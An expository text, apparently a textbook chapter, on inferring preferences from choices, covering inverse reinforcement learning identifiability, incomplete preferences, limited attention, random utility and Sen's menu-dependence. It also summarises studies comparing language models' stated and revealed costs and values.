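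To tell Carla and Dev apart, the observer needs to learn about their beliefs or values in some other way. One option is to change their beliefs. If both trust a forecast that gives rain a 50% chance, Carla will still accept the bet that wins $10 or loses $15, but Dev will now refuse it. Another option is to use a prize that is worth the same to each of them in any weather, if the observer can find one.

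The observer can also ask them how likely rain is, which works if their answers match the beliefs they act on. Paying them in dollars for accuracy could bring the problem back, because Carla values a dollar more when it rains.

### Measuring a language model's beliefs separately

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the same medical cases in separate prompts. One prompt asked directly for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. Another asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning levels. All of them date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current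 models.

An observer could not have inferred from the decisions alone how a model weighed different errors. Suppose, leaving deferral aside, that a model diagnoses a patient with diabetes. If it gives diabetes a probability of 30%, it must treat a missed case as more than 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm, since otherwise ruling diabetes out would have had a lower expected loss. If it gives diabetes a probability of 60%, it could make the same diagnosis while treating a missed case as somewhat *less* bad than a false alarm.

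Yamin and colleagues then used these probabilities to estimate three costs for each model: the cost of a false alarm, of a missed case and of a deferral. If the probability of the condition is p, diagnosing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, ruling it out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case, and deferring has a fixed cost. They assumed that a model is more likely to take actions with lower expected costs, and found the costs that made the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because doubling all three costs and the amount of randomness in the model's choices would leave the predictions unchanged.

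Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that had the lowest expected cost, first under the models' stated costs and then under the fitted costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability in the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
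| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match those decisions. Some of the models also deferred almost every time under the basic prompt. A very low cost of deferral perfectly fits a rule that always defers, much as any shopper passes GARP when the budgets don't cross. A useful check would be how well fitted costs describe an agent that decides at random or follows a fixed rule.

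The estimates also rely on the models' reported probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios under the basic prompt by at most 2.5%. Asking for the probabilities in a differently framed prompt also made little difference. Neither check rules out a consistent gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on. The fitted costs would compensate for such a gap, just as Carla's higher value for money in the rain makes up for her lower probability.

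Yamin and colleagues then tried to change the models' costs and beliefs one at a time. When a prompt told a model which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The researchers also predicted how much changing only the costs would improve results, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had in effect adopted instead of those in the prompt.

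Changing only the beliefs worked less well. Yamin and colleagues gave the models accurate probabilities and predicted the effect by assuming that the models would weigh deferring against making an error as they had before. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the prediction let this weighting change too, because with a probability in the prompt the models behaved as if deferring had become worse relative to making an error. The same problem could affect the forecast method for separating Carla from Dev, which works only if new information changes beliefs but not values.

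### When one action leads to the next

In the examples so far, the agent's choices didn't affect its later options. Often they do, and the agent may choose an action because of that effect.

Computer scientists describe such problems with an *environment*, which consists of

- a set of states the agent can be in,
- the actions it can take,
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another,
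- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait.

A *reward function* specifies how much the agent gains at each step, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer starts with the environment and the policy and tries to work out the reward function.

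Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when it lies on a shortest path to x. The agent might also get no reward anywhere, because then every policy is equally good.

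In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a more systematic kind of ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy stays the same. To see why, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

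The potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it starts, so every path gains or loses the same amount.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a café has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has a potential of 0. Entering the café brings an extra reward of 9. Leaving one step later brings a penalty of 10, discounted to 9 at the moment of entering. If the agent stays in the café forever, it loses 1 on every step, and the discounted total of these losses is also 9. Either way, the penalties cancel the reward, so an observer can't tell this agent from one that doesn't care about cafés.

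Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity is left in one environment. They consider an agent that randomises, taking better actions more often. This should help the observer, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another, and not only which is best. They write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ for how random the agent is. For *any* choice of numbers v(s), the reward

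f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a may lead to)

produces the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then the value to the agent of being in state s. The observer can't tell how far an action is attractive in itself and how far it is attractive because of where it leads.

On a grid with 100 squares and five actions, the reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities on each square must add up to 1. The other 100 are the unknown values of the squares. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment, the observer can recover the reward only up to changes in potential and changes to the rewards for actions the agent never takes.

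An observer who only wants to imitate the agent in its current environment can ignore this ambiguity, because every reward function that fits leads to the same behaviour there. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes most earlier work as having roughly this aim. But the ambiguity matters if the observer wants to predict what the agent would do after its environment changes, because reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

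### Watching the agent somewhere else

The observer can use the same disagreement to learn more. On Amin and Singh's grid, the observer can put up walls so that the agent has to choose between x and y. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that y is rewarding and learns something about how it compares with x.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on which state it is in. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the zero and unit of the reward scale, which are arbitrary, like those of a utility scale, and don't affect behaviour in any environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer hasn't tried the right environments, and further experiments can remove it.

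They prove this for an observer who can decide where every action leads. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst state. The observer then uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to measure the reward of every other state on a scale from 0 to 1. For each one, the agent chooses between staying there and taking gambles, at different odds, between the best state and the worst.

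The observer can test many states in the same environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, the observer needs about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to measure the others to within 0.01. These low counts depend on Amin and Singh's assumption that the observer learns what the agent would do in every state of each environment. An observer who saw only one path through each environment would learn much less.

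Real observers usually can't decide where every action leads. In a more realistic simulation, Amin and Singh let the observer do nothing but build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single environment misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. A later section covers how to choose a good sequence of environments.

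Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify their randomising agent's reward function, except for a constant added everywhere, from its policies in two environments. The observer must know how random the agent is, the reward function f(s,a) must be the same in both environments, and the environments must differ in the right way. Policies under two different discount factors can also be enough.

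*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps show when observing an agent's policies in two environments fails to identify its reward. The policy in each environment fits a family of rewards, which differ from the true reward by some potential. A false reward fits both policies if it belongs to both families. With 100 squares and five actions, such a reward would have to satisfy 500 equations with only 200 unknown potential values, so it usually doesn't exist.

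Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't always help. Suppose the agent is on a train and can't affect where the train goes next. Its actions show which activities it likes at each station, but not which stations it prefers, because it never chooses between them. Moving it to a train with a different route doesn't change that. The observer needs environments in which the agent's actions have varied effects on where it ends up. Even then, if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the agent's policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

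Both results also require limits on what the reward can depend on. The café agent got a bonus for *entering* the café, so its reward depended on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Ng and colleagues' cancellation works in every environment with the same discount factor. If the observer allows rewards of this kind, building new roads will never reveal whether the agent cares about entering and leaving cafés. Amin and Singh rule out such rewards by assuming that only the current state matters, and Cao and colleagues do so by assuming that f(s,a) stays the same when the effects of actions change. These are assumptions about what the agent cares about, and the observer has to justify them in some other way.

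More recent work confirms that the choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies the related problem of teaching a reward function to a machine through examples and other feedback, and compares two grids with the same white and grey squares in different layouts. In the first layout, even unlimited feedback leaves so many possible rewards that a machine trained there can fail in the second. Training in the second layout produces a reward that works in both. The results differ because the paths available in each layout separate different combinations of squares. If every path crossed the same number of grey squares, for instance, no amount of feedback about paths could show whether grey squares were good or bad.

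### An agent that makes mistakes

All of these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, either by always taking the best action or by randomising in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner* as whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer now has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy.

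They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is very short: take the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is. So if the observer places no limits on the agent's errors, any behaviour fits any goal. Suppose that someone eats cake every evening. This person may

- want to eat cake, and do what they want;
- want nothing, and eat cake out of habit;
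- want to avoid cake, and always do the opposite of what they want.

Watching the person in new environments doesn't show what they want. Someone whose preferences are the opposite of the cake lover's, and who always acts against their own preferences, behaves like the cake lover in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the perverse explanations can't be dismissed as more complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation from habit is simpler than either, since it is little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to imply. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would be longer, so a preference for simple explanations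 would favour the wrong ones.

This part of the argument is less secure than the short proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. They argue only that the result holds for reasonable languages, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

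In practice, an observer who wants to help the agent may pursue the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far a policy falls short of the best one. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then any policy the observer adopts will, under some reward function, fall short by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the agent's goals or errors that can't come from observation. People seem to share many of these, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Even a fairly weak assumption can rule out some explanations of behaviour. For example, Chambers and colleagues assume that an agent is more likely than not to pick the option it prefers from any pair, which rules out a person who always does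 the opposite of what they want. A later section explains how concern for privacy can also account for any choice.

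## Indifference, inattention and random choice

An agent that takes x from a menu containing y may not prefer x. It may find the two equally good, be unable to compare them, or not have noticed y. Its choices may also vary, so that it would take y tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allowed errors of any kind, so the observer could not infer the agent's preferences from its choices. The four explanations above are narrower, and an observer can partly distinguish them by offering the right menus.

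### Indifference and indecision

Suppose someone has to choose between a bookshop gift card and a restaurant gift card, and takes the bookshop card. They may prefer it, they may be *indifferent* (ranking the cards equally), or they may be *undecided* (not ranking them), in which case their preference is *incomplete*.

A small improvement can distinguish indifference from indecision. If the observer adds £1 to the bookshop card, someone who was indifferent will now prefer it. Someone who was undecided may stay undecided, because £1 doesn't settle whether they would rather read or eat out. But if people have to pick one card both before and after the £1 is added, an undecided person may pick the bookshop card both times, just as an indifferent person may. To tell them apart, the observer also has to let people choose both cards or neither.

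Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, describes an experiment that allowed this. In a laboratory in St Andrews, 282 subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four options. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. Subjects could tick as many options as they liked, and half of them could also tick "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject saw one of the 50 menus again, drawn at random, and took home one option from it. They also had £2.40 in cash, and how much of it they kept depended on what they had ticked on that menu:

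- Subjects who had ticked some of the options now picked one. They kept £2.40 if they had ticked it before and £1.20 if they hadn't.
- Subjects who had ticked everything received a random option and kept £2.40.
- Subjects who had deferred now picked an option and kept £2.10.

Deferring therefore cost 30p, and a change of mind cost £1.20. A subject with a favourite had a reason not to tick everything, because they might then receive something worse (a later section covers payment for one randomly drawn choice). A subject who was indifferent between all the options lost nothing by ticking them all. The incentives are weaker for someone who ticks three options out of four, because they still make the final pick and adding an option they like less takes only a click. Gerasimou looked for signs that subjects were keeping their options open and found no notable pattern, but the experiment may still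 overstate indifference.

Gerasimou compared each subject's choices with three rules. *Utility maximisation* means ticking every top-ranked option, with ties allowed. The other two rules assume an incomplete preference. *Undominated choice* means ticking every option that nothing else on the menu beats. *Dominant choice* means ticking only options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and deferring if there are none.

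To see how these differ, let a be the bookshop card, a⁺ the same card with £1 added, and b the restaurant card. The undecided agents in this table can't compare b with either bookshop card.

| Menu | Indifferent between a and b | Undecided, undominated choice | Undecided, dominant choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} | ticks both | ticks both | defers |
| {a⁺, b} | ticks a⁺ | ticks both | defers |
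| {a⁺, a, b} | ticks a⁺ | ticks a⁺ and b | defers |

Undominated choice separates indifference from an inability to compare less reliably than the table suggests. Under this rule, an agent that can't compare a with b but prefers a⁺ to b would tick the same options as the indifferent agent on every menu. In general, an observer can redescribe any indifference under undominated choice as an inability to compare. Dominant choice doesn't have this problem. When two options are on the menu, the agent always ticks or rejects them together if it is indifferent between them, and ticks neither if it can't compare them.

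Gerasimou counted a rule as fitting a subject if the subject's choices over the 50 menus were within 5 mistakes of a perfect fit. Ticking only one of two equally good options counted as half a mistake. Simulated subjects who ticked at random never came closer than about 14 mistakes. The table leaves out nine people who always deferred or always ticked everything.

| Best-fitting rule | Had to choose (138 subjects) | Could defer (135 subjects) | All 273 |
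| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility maximisation | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Undominated choice | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| Dominant choice | 0% | 27% | 14% |
| None of the three | 44% | 45% | 45% |

Utility maximisation fitted twice as many subjects when they had to choose, which suggests that forcing a choice can make undecided people appear to have a complete ranking. The two groups took part in different sessions, some of them two years apart, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In both groups, about 80% of the subjects whose choices fitted a rule had at least one tie in their ranking. Of the 37 people whom dominant choice fitted best, 30 were indifferent between some options and undecided between others.

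The deferrals seem to have depended on the menus. Subjects took about 6 seconds to defer on a menu of two options and 13 seconds on a menu of four, so they were probably not just clicking through. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), an earlier experiment in which subjects could tick only one option, also found that dominant choice explained the choices of most deferring subjects better than utility maximisation did.

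It is less certain which rule each person followed. When Gerasimou split each subject's record in half, the same rule fitted best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 fitted subjects who had to choose, but for only 15 of the 74 who could defer. Another 17 of those 74 changed from an incomplete preference to utility maximisation, perhaps because they made up their minds during the experiment. Some of the switching may also be noise, because each half contains less data than the full record.

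### Language models that can answer "depends"

Allowing neutral answers can also change what an observer concludes about a language model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, which gave each model a *stated* ranking. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflicted, which gave a *revealed* ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

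In some conditions the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out when they computed the rankings.

- With no neutral answers allowed, the match varied widely between models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2.
- With neutral answers allowed only for the stated ranking, the match improved markedly. The same Llama model rose to about 0.7.
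- With neutral answers allowed for both rankings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing weak comparisons. When a model has to choose between two values it barely distinguishes, its choice adds noise to its stated ranking, and a neutral answer removes that comparison. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas removed too many comparisons, because some models gave them in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model answers "depends" 95% of the time, only 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas are left to rank 16 values. A low correlation is then weak evidence about whether the model acts on the values it states, because the observer has hardly measured the revealed ranking.

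The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. "Equal preference" suggests indifference, while "depends" could mean that the model is undecided or that the question left out something important. Gerasimou's subjects paid 30p to defer, but the models faced no penalty for answering "depends", so a model may give that answer out of habit even when it would consistently choose one side.

A more basic objection to questions that demand a bare A or B is that the answers may not reflect any preference. A person who is asked which of two states of the world they would prefer might think the question makes no sense, or want neither, and answer only because they have to. Their answer might be unrelated to what they would do if the outcome depended on them. Defenders reply that meaningless answers wouldn't form a pattern, so if an agent's answers to hundreds of pairs fit one ranking, something must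 be producing that ranking. They add that an indifferent agent's answers split evenly when the observer repeats the question.

This reply shows that the answers follow some rule, but the rule may have little to do with the outcomes, as with the man who always took the top file. An observer can check by swapping the labels, since an agent that answers A in both orders is responding to the label. If the observer only averages over the two orders, this agent will look indifferent. The observer can also reword the question to make clear that choosing one outcome means losing the other, or test whether the agent will give anything up to get the outcome it picked.

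### Options the agent didn't notice

A shopper who takes strawberry jam from a shelf may not have seen the apricot jam next to it. In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed that choices can sometimes reveal what an agent noticed. They assume that the agent takes the best option among those it notices, and that removing an option it hadn't noticed doesn't change which others it notices. The observer can then use this rule:

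*If the agent takes x from a menu, and takes something else once y is gone, then it had noticed y and prefers x to y.*

To prove this, suppose the agent hadn't noticed y. Removing y would then leave the set of noticed options unchanged, so the agent would still take x, the best of them. But it took something else when y was removed, so it must have noticed y. Since it still took x when y was available, it prefers x to y.

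The rule explains choices that looked contradictory in the first section, where an agent took b from {a,b,c} and then a from {a,b}. Removing c changed the choice, so the agent had noticed c and prefers b to c. The choices don't show where a ranks. The agent may prefer a to b but have overlooked a on the longer menu, or it may prefer b to a but have overlooked b on the shorter one.

The observer learns less from an agent that never violates the weak axiom than from one that does. Removing an option that this agent didn't take never changes its choice, so the observer never sees the kind of change that would reveal a preference. The agent might notice only one option on each menu, in which case any ranking would fit its choices.

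The assumption that removing unnoticed options doesn't change what a person notices can also fail. A shopper facing thirty jams may notice only the two nearest brands. If the shop removes ten jams the shopper never looked at, the shelf becomes easier to scan, and the shopper may find a better jam and choose it. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the shopper had noticed one of the ten.

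*Stochastic choice and consideration sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) assumes instead that the agent notices each option with a fixed probability. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, but notices x only 30% of the time and y 80% of the time, independently. If it notices neither, it takes nothing.

| Menu | Takes x | Takes y | Takes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {x, y} | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| {x} | 30% | – | 70% |
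| {y} | – | 80% | 20% |

The 56% is the probability that the agent notices y but not x, or 0.8 × 0.7. The agent takes y almost twice as often as x, so an observer who ranked the options by frequency would get the order backwards. The observer can find the right order by removing each option in turn. Without x, the share of y rises from 56% to 80%, because the agent sometimes passed over y for x. Without y, the share of x stays at 30%, because the agent never passed over x for y. When an option is offered alone, its share is also the probability that the agent notices it.

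### Making options harder to consider

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested ideas like these by varying how much effort it took to consider the options. They collected 12,297 choices between gambles from 2,135 people online, covering every possible menu. To understand the gambles, participants had to do a simple mental task, which came in three levels of difficulty. Each menu also had a default that was worse than the gambles but took almost no effort to understand.

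The default lets the observer measure attention separately from preference. If people take it only when they have considered nothing else, the share who take it from each menu depends only on attention. Aguiar and colleagues used these shares to work out how often people considered each set of gambles, and then asked which preferences would explain the remaining choices.

Aguiar and colleagues first tested a theory in which everyone considers every option and people differ only in their preferences. The combined data from all three difficulty levels contradicted it. The theory fitted the hardest and easiest levels separately, but only if people's preferences changed with difficulty. A theory in which people also overlook options fitted all three levels with the same mix of preferences. Under this theory, the researchers estimate that as many as 24% of people missed their best option at the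 hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

These percentages depend on how the theory describes attention. Aguiar and colleagues gave every set of options a weight, and assumed that the probability of considering a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that the menu allows. This assumption is more flexible than full attention, so it had a better chance of fitting. Manzini and Mariotti's simpler assumption, that people notice each option independently, failed at the middle and easiest levels. Aguiar and colleagues prove that if attention can vary freely from menu to menu, every pattern of choices fits the theory, so some restriction is essential.

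### Random utility and the logit rule

Even an agent that considers every option may choose differently when it sees the same menu again. *Random utility* theory, the full-attention theory that Aguiar and colleagues tested, describes this by giving each ranking a probability. Before each choice, the agent draws a ranking at random and takes the best option according to that ranking. The theory also describes a population in which each person has a fixed ranking, and the probability of a ranking is the share of people who have it. In both cases, the probability of choosing x from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else on the menu.

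It follows that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing x, because any ranking that puts x first on the longer menu also puts it first on the shorter one.

The best-known special case is the *logit rule*. Each option x has a fixed utility v(x), to which the agent adds a random error, drawn separately for each option. If the errors follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, then

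probability of choosing x = e^v(x) / (the sum of e^v(y) over every option y on the menu).

The agent chooses x over y about 73% of the time if v(x) is 1 higher than v(y), and about 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. As with Cao and colleagues' randomising agent, the observer can infer how strong a preference is from these frequencies only if they know how large the errors are.

The logit rule also restricts how people switch between options. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a standard example. A commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. One would expect the two buses to split the old bus trips, leaving the car with half of all trips. But the logit rule gives all three options the same utility and so the same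 probability, which cuts the car's share to a third. The rule keeps the ratio between the probabilities of car and blue bus fixed, whatever else is on the menu. Random utility in general doesn't require this. For instance, the commuter's errors for the two buses could be identical, so that anything that makes one bus attractive that day makes the other attractive too.

Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, point out that in standard random utility models two options have exactly equal utility with probability zero. So if an agent takes each option half the time, in the model it strictly prefers one on half the occasions and the other on the rest. An agent that is always indifferent and tosses a coin would produce the same frequencies, and so would an undecided agent that has to pick something. Gerasimou's menus could help separate these cases, because they let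 the agent select both options or defer.

### Two populations that no menu can tell apart

Suppose that an observer knows exactly what share of a population would choose each option from every possible menu. This still may not reveal which rankings people have. Write abcd for the ranking with a first, then b, c and d, and compare two populations:

- in the first, half the people rank the options abcd and half badc;
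- in the second, half rank them abdc and half bacd.

| Menu | First population | Second population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contains both a and b | half take a, half take b | half take a, half take b |
| contains a but not b | everyone takes a | everyone takes a |
| contains b but not a | everyone takes b | everyone takes b |
| {c, d} | half take c, half take d | half take c, half take d |

The table covers every menu with a real choice, and the two columns are identical. Yet the populations have no ranking in common. People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. A shop that ran out of a and b would need to know which population it was serving before it could offer each regular buyer of a the better substitute.

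The observer can tell the two populations apart by having each person choose twice, once from {a,b} and once from {c,d}. Everyone who takes a will then take c in the first population and d in the second. This doesn't work for a single agent that draws a new ranking before each choice, because its two choices are independent.

An assumption about how people differ can sometimes replace the second choice. Suppose the options are gambles, a is safer than b, c is safer than d, and people differ only in how risk-averse they are. The more risk-averse people should then prefer both a and c, which fits the first population and rules out the second. Aguiar and colleagues used this assumption about risk aversion to recover a single distribution of preferences from their data.

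### Menus chosen to suit the agent

All these comparisons between menus assume that the groups who see different menus have the same mix of preferences. Aguiar and colleagues could ensure this because they set the menus themselves, but online platforms often show people what they are expected to like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead an observer.

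Wang imagines a food delivery platform with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria. Half of its users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. An expensive second sushi restaurant joins, and nobody wants to order from it. The platform's software shows the newcomer mostly to users who have ordered sushi before. With 1,000 users, the numbers might look like this:

| | See the short list (sushi, pizza) | See the long list (sushi, pizza, expensive sushi) |
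| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer sushi | 50 | 450 |
| Prefer pizza | 450 | 50 |
| Share ordering from the first sushi restaurant | 10% | 90% |

Every user ordered their favourite, and adding the expensive restaurant changed nobody's choice. But the two lists went to users with different tastes, so the addition seems to raise the first sushi restaurant's share from 10% to 90%. Random utility doesn't allow an added option to raise another option's share, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the expensive restaurant makes the ordinary one look like good value. If everyone had seen the same list, the share would have been 50% on either one.

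Wang proves that any choice data could have come from a population of people who always take their favourite option, if the menus they saw depended on their preferences in the right way. We can construct such a population by attributing each observed choice to someone who likes that option best of all. So an observer who doesn't know how people came to see their menus can't show from choice frequencies alone that those people are irrational.

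The data can still be informative if the observer also records how many people saw each menu and assumes that they chose their favourites. In the example, both lists offered sushi and pizza, and everyone took one or the other. Each order therefore shows which of the two that user prefers, and across both lists 500 of the 1,000 users prefer sushi. If everyone saw the long list, between 45% and 50% would order from the first sushi restaurant, because the 450 who did so from the long list would do so again, but the 50 who ordered sushi from the short list might have preferred the newcomer.

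Such ranges are narrow only when the menus overlap enough. Suppose the platform had shown half of its users only the two sushi restaurants and the other half only the pizzeria and the expensive sushi restaurant, and nobody had ordered the expensive sushi. No user would have chosen between ordinary sushi and pizza, so the share preferring sushi could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Wang shows that data from several cities can replace the range with an exact figure. The mix of preferences has to differ enough between the cities, the platform has to assign menus by the same rule everywhere, and that rule may depend on a user's preferences only through what the user is predicted to order from the menu. A platform that tests different rules in different cities would break the second condition. An observer who can control the menus could more simply assign them at random.

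## Separating motives by changing what is on offer

Someone who gives money away may want the other person to have it, may enjoy giving, or may want to avoid feeling mean. All three motives can lead to the same choice. To separate them, an observer needs a menu on which they lead to different choices.

### The last apple and the cup of tea

A dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Call taking nothing x and the apples y and z. The guest chooses x from {x,y} but y from {x,y,z}, which violates the weak axiom, although the behaviour is not confused.

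In a second example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses the person's choice between tea and home, even though they never wanted the cocaine.

Both examples come from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's goals, values or norms.

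The two examples break the axiom for different reasons. The visitor learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine. An observer could check this by letting the visitor learn about the cocaine from someone else. If the information is what matters, the visitor will then stay at home even when the acquaintance offers only tea. The guest learns nothing new from the second apple, but can take an apple without being rude when there are two.

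Observers can learn more about the guest's motive by changing how the apple is offered. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, imagines a guest called Mike who leaves the last apple on the plate but accepts it when the host hands it to him. He refuses it when another guest, who is drunk, hands it to him and yells "to hell with good manners". Mike has the same two options each time, an apple or nothing. If he only wanted to leave the last apple for somebody else, he would have refused it from the host too. He seems to care about how taking it would look.

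### Describing the options more finely

One reply to Sen is that his agents never faced the same option twice. Taking the last apple is different from taking one of two, so a guest who declines the first and accepts the second hasn't reversed any preference. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how this works for the tea. Suppose the visitor ranks the possible outcomes like this, best first:

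1. tea in a house without cocaine
2. staying at home
3. tea in a house with cocaine
4. taking cocaine

When the acquaintance offers only tea, accepting could lead to the first outcome or the third, and the visitor thinks the risk is worth taking. Once the acquaintance also offers cocaine, accepting tea can only lead to the third outcome, which the visitor considers worse than staying at home. The same ranking of outcomes therefore explains why the visitor accepts tea in the first case and declines it in the second.

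But the same method can explain any set of choices. The earlier agent took a from {a,b}, b from {b,c} and c from {a,c}. We can rename its options "a when b is available", "a when c is available", and so on. Each of the six new options appears on only one menu, so no choices from these menus could contradict each other. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* explains the philosopher John Broome's objection that redescription can make the requirements of rationality empty in this way. In a passage that Jullien quotes, Sen similarly calls such descriptions "quite hopeless" for judging consistency across menus, because they change whenever the menu does.

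Bossert and Suzumura propose a compromise in which the observer lists the options that a norm forbids on each menu and requires only that the agent choose the best of the permitted ones. The weak axiom and its relatives then apply to the permitted options. If good manners forbid taking the last apple, a guest who leaves it reveals nothing about whether they like apples, but a guest who takes one of two apples reveals that they prefer an apple to nothing.

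Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options, so an observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the agent didn't take. The test is informative only if the observer knows the norm from some other source.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) instead describes each option by the properties that motivate the agent. These can include properties that depend on the menu, such as whether taking the option would be polite. If Mike cares about apples and politeness, the observer can predict what he will do with the last pear. The observer could not predict this from the description "an apple when there are two apples", because it applies to only one menu.

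### Changing the price of giving

Economists often study motives for giving with the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, divides money between themselves and someone who has no say. Suppose a dictator has 30 tokens and gives away 15. They may want both people to have the same amount, or they may care only about the total, however it is divided.

The observer can separate these motives by changing the *price of giving*, the number of tokens the dictator gives up for each token the other person receives. The table shows how dictators with 30 tokens would divide them, listing the dictator's own tokens first.

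| What the dictator wants to maximise | Price ½ | Price 1 | Price 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own tokens | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| The total | 0, 60 | any division | 30, 0 |
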